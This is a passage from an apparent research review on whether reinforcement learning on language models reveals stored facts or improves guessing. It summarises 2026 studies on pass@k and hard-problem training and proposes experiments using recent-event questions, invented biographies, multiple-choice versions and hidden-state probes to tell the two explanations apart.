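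Their experiment is stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Yang and colleagues similarly found that questions with no correct samples were the most useful. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the original model if researchers choose and order the problems carefully.

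On the other side, *What Outcome RL Buys* compared 20 RL-trained models with their originals in October 2026. Problems that the original had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores on any of four test sets. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They find that hard problems are the most effective at extending what a model can solve, but that after long training on them it can no longer solve some easier ones. The total number of problems it can solve would then rise in areas where the original model was weak and fall where it was strong.

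If this is right, there may be no general answer for facts either. The result could depend on how well a model already recalls a given kind of fact. Most of these studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the much larger training runs at the leading companies.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The easiest test needs no new training. Yang and colleagues drew up to 256 samples per question before and after RL, so they could count the questions that only one of the two models got right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the original model solved but the trained model did not. A second batch of samples from the original model would show how many apparent gains and losses come from resampling alone.

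This would show whether RL reaches new answers, but not whether the old ones were memories. Other tests could, because the two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If RL exposed stored facts | If RL improved guessing or wording |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about facts the model cannot have stored | Little or no gain | A gain similar to that on ordinary questions |
| Right answer against matched wrong ones, before RL | The right answer usually ranks first | The right answer ranks first about as often as any other |
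| Multiple-choice versions of repaired questions, before RL | Mostly correct | Near the guess rate |
| Repaired questions in new wordings, after RL | Mostly correct | Often wrong, or the same answer appears for other subjects |

The most informative control would use facts that the model cannot have stored, such as facts about events after its training data ends. If accuracy rose by 14 points on ordinary questions and by 3 on equally hard questions about recent events, better guessing and wording would explain about 3 points and stored information would explain the other 11. The recent questions would have to be no easier to guess or infer than the ordinary ones, which is difficult to arrange because many recent events involve people and places that appear in the training data.

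Invented biographies avoid that problem. Researchers could train a model on biographies of 2,000 invented people and withhold another 2,000 with details drawn from the same lists. They would check that the model rarely answered questions about either group correctly, then run RL on ordinary questions about real people. If RL works by making stored facts easier to recall, accuracy should rise for the people in the training text and stay at the level expected from guessing for the others. Varying the number and wording of the biographies would also show how well the model must have learned a fact before RL can improve recall of it.

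For real facts, researchers should score the right answer and its matched alternatives before RL for every repaired question, including those where the right answer had not appeared in a sample. If RL only made well-known answers more probable, it would also make well-known wrong answers to other questions more probable, which researchers could measure directly.

The multiple-choice test needs equally careful options, and it should include questions that the model still gets wrong after RL. If the original model recognised the answers to these as often as the answers to questions that RL corrected, recognition would show that it had stored the facts but would not explain why RL made only some of them easier to recall.

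Finally, researchers could compare hidden states before and after RL. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) did this for arithmetic and concluded that RL changed the model's output distribution but not its internal representations of reasoning errors. If the tail account is right about facts, a probe should already rank "Erlangen" above well-matched wrong towns before RL, and that ranking should change little when RL changes the model's answer from "Göttingen" to "Erlangen". If the probe ranked "Erlangen" first only after RL, training would have done more than make a stored answer easier to state.
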